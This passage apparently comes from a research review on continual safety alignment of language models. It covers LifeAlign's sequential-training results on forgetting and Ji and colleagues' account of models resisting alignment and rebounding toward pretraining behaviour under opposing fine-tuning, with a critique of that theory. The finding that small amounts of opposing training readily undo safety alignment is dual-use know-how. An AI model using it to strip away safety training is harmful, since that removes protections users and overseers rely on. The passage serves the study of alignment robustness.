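In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried larger updates. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six alignment datasets in turn, covering instruction following, human-like answers, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness. Each stage used SFT and then preference optimisation, with no online RL.

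They report the average score after all six tasks, and backward transfer, the average change in a task's score between the end of its own training and the end of the sequence. With six tasks, the average score just after each task is

$$\text{score when learned}=\text{final score}-\tfrac56\times\text{backward transfer}$$

This calculation separates learning from forgetting. In plain sequential training, the final score was 39.7 and the backward transfer was −9.2, so the average score on tasks just after the model learned them was 47.4. The table applies the same calculation to several methods, using scores from a language-model judge.

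| Method | When learned | After all six |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each task alone | 54.8 | – |
| One after another | 47.4 | 39.7 |
| One after another, with replay | 54.7 | 49.1 |
| Separate update directions (O-LoRA) | 63.9 | 48.7 |
| LifeAlign | 56.3 | 57.4 |
| All tasks together | – | 57.0 |

Plain sequential training fell 7.4 points short of training on each task alone, even before any later forgetting. A loss of plasticity could explain the shortfall, but mixing in old examples almost removed it, and O-LoRA did better on new tasks than training on them alone. The model could evidently still learn after six updates. Forgetting was the more consistent problem, since every method in the table that trained on tasks in turn, except LifeAlign, did worse on them later.

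LifeAlign also replays old examples, and it trains less strongly on preferences the model has already learned by multiplying the usual preference loss by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the model's confidence in the preferred response relative to the rejected one. At a confidence of 0.5 the multiplier is 0.25, and at 0.9 it is 0.01. After each task, LifeAlign also removes the smallest parts of the weight change and halves the part that overlaps with earlier updates. Removing both the loss multiplier and this adjustment to the weight change, while keeping the replay, lowered the final score from 57.4 to 49.1.

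### Do models spring back toward pretraining?

A model might learn each safety update and then lose it easily. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models are elastic, and that as a result pretrained models tend to keep their original behaviour during alignment (resistance), and more deeply aligned models return to that behaviour faster when later training pushes against the alignment (rebound).

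Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data. A small new dataset makes the model fit its older data less well, and the smaller of the older datasets suffers more:

$$\frac{d\gamma_{\text{align}}}{dl}=\Theta\left(\frac{|D_{\text{pre}}|}{|D_{\text{align}}|}\cdot\frac{d\gamma_{\text{pre}}}{dl}\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how poorly the model compresses a dataset, $l$ is the relative size of the new data, and $\Theta$ means in proportion to, up to a constant factor. If pretraining used 10 trillion tokens and alignment used 100 million, the fit to the alignment data worsens on the order of 100,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring much further.

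*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises Ji and colleagues' tests of resistance and rebound. To test resistance, they compared the loss when training towards alignment with the loss when training back towards the earlier model, and it was consistently lower on the way back. To test rebound, they trained models on different amounts of aligned data, then on data of the opposite kind. Models with more aligned data performed better at first but deteriorated faster. They also report that elasticity increases with model size and the amount of pretraining data.

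The experiments are good evidence that further training can easily undo alignment, but the theory is a weaker explanation of why. It treats the model as if it learned all its data at once, so it leaves out the order of training and the learning rate. Taken literally, it also suggests that alignment is nearly impossible, because alignment data are a tiny fraction of the total, but SFT on about 1,000 examples doubled the safety score of the distilled DeepSeek model.

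A more aligned model can also decline faster without being pulled more strongly towards pretraining. Suppose each round of opposing training removes 20% of the distance between a model and its original behaviour. In the first round, a model 20 points away loses 4 points, while one 10 points away loses 2. The first model still remains more aligned than the second after every round. There would be stronger evidence for rebound if the model that started out more aligned ended up less aligned than the other after the same opposing training.

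Elasticity in this sense is almost the opposite of lost plasticity, because a model that returns to its old behaviour after a little training is still learning quickly from new data. Even if every safety update works as well as the last, developers could still have to repeat it after each round of capability training.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* uses the elastic account to choose training data. It finds that the examples most likely to pull the model back from its earlier alignment are those with large gradients, where the aligned model's predictions differ most from the training targets. But a large gradient can also mean that the model has a lot to learn from an example, so avoiding such examples to protect earlier alignment could slow the learning of new skills.
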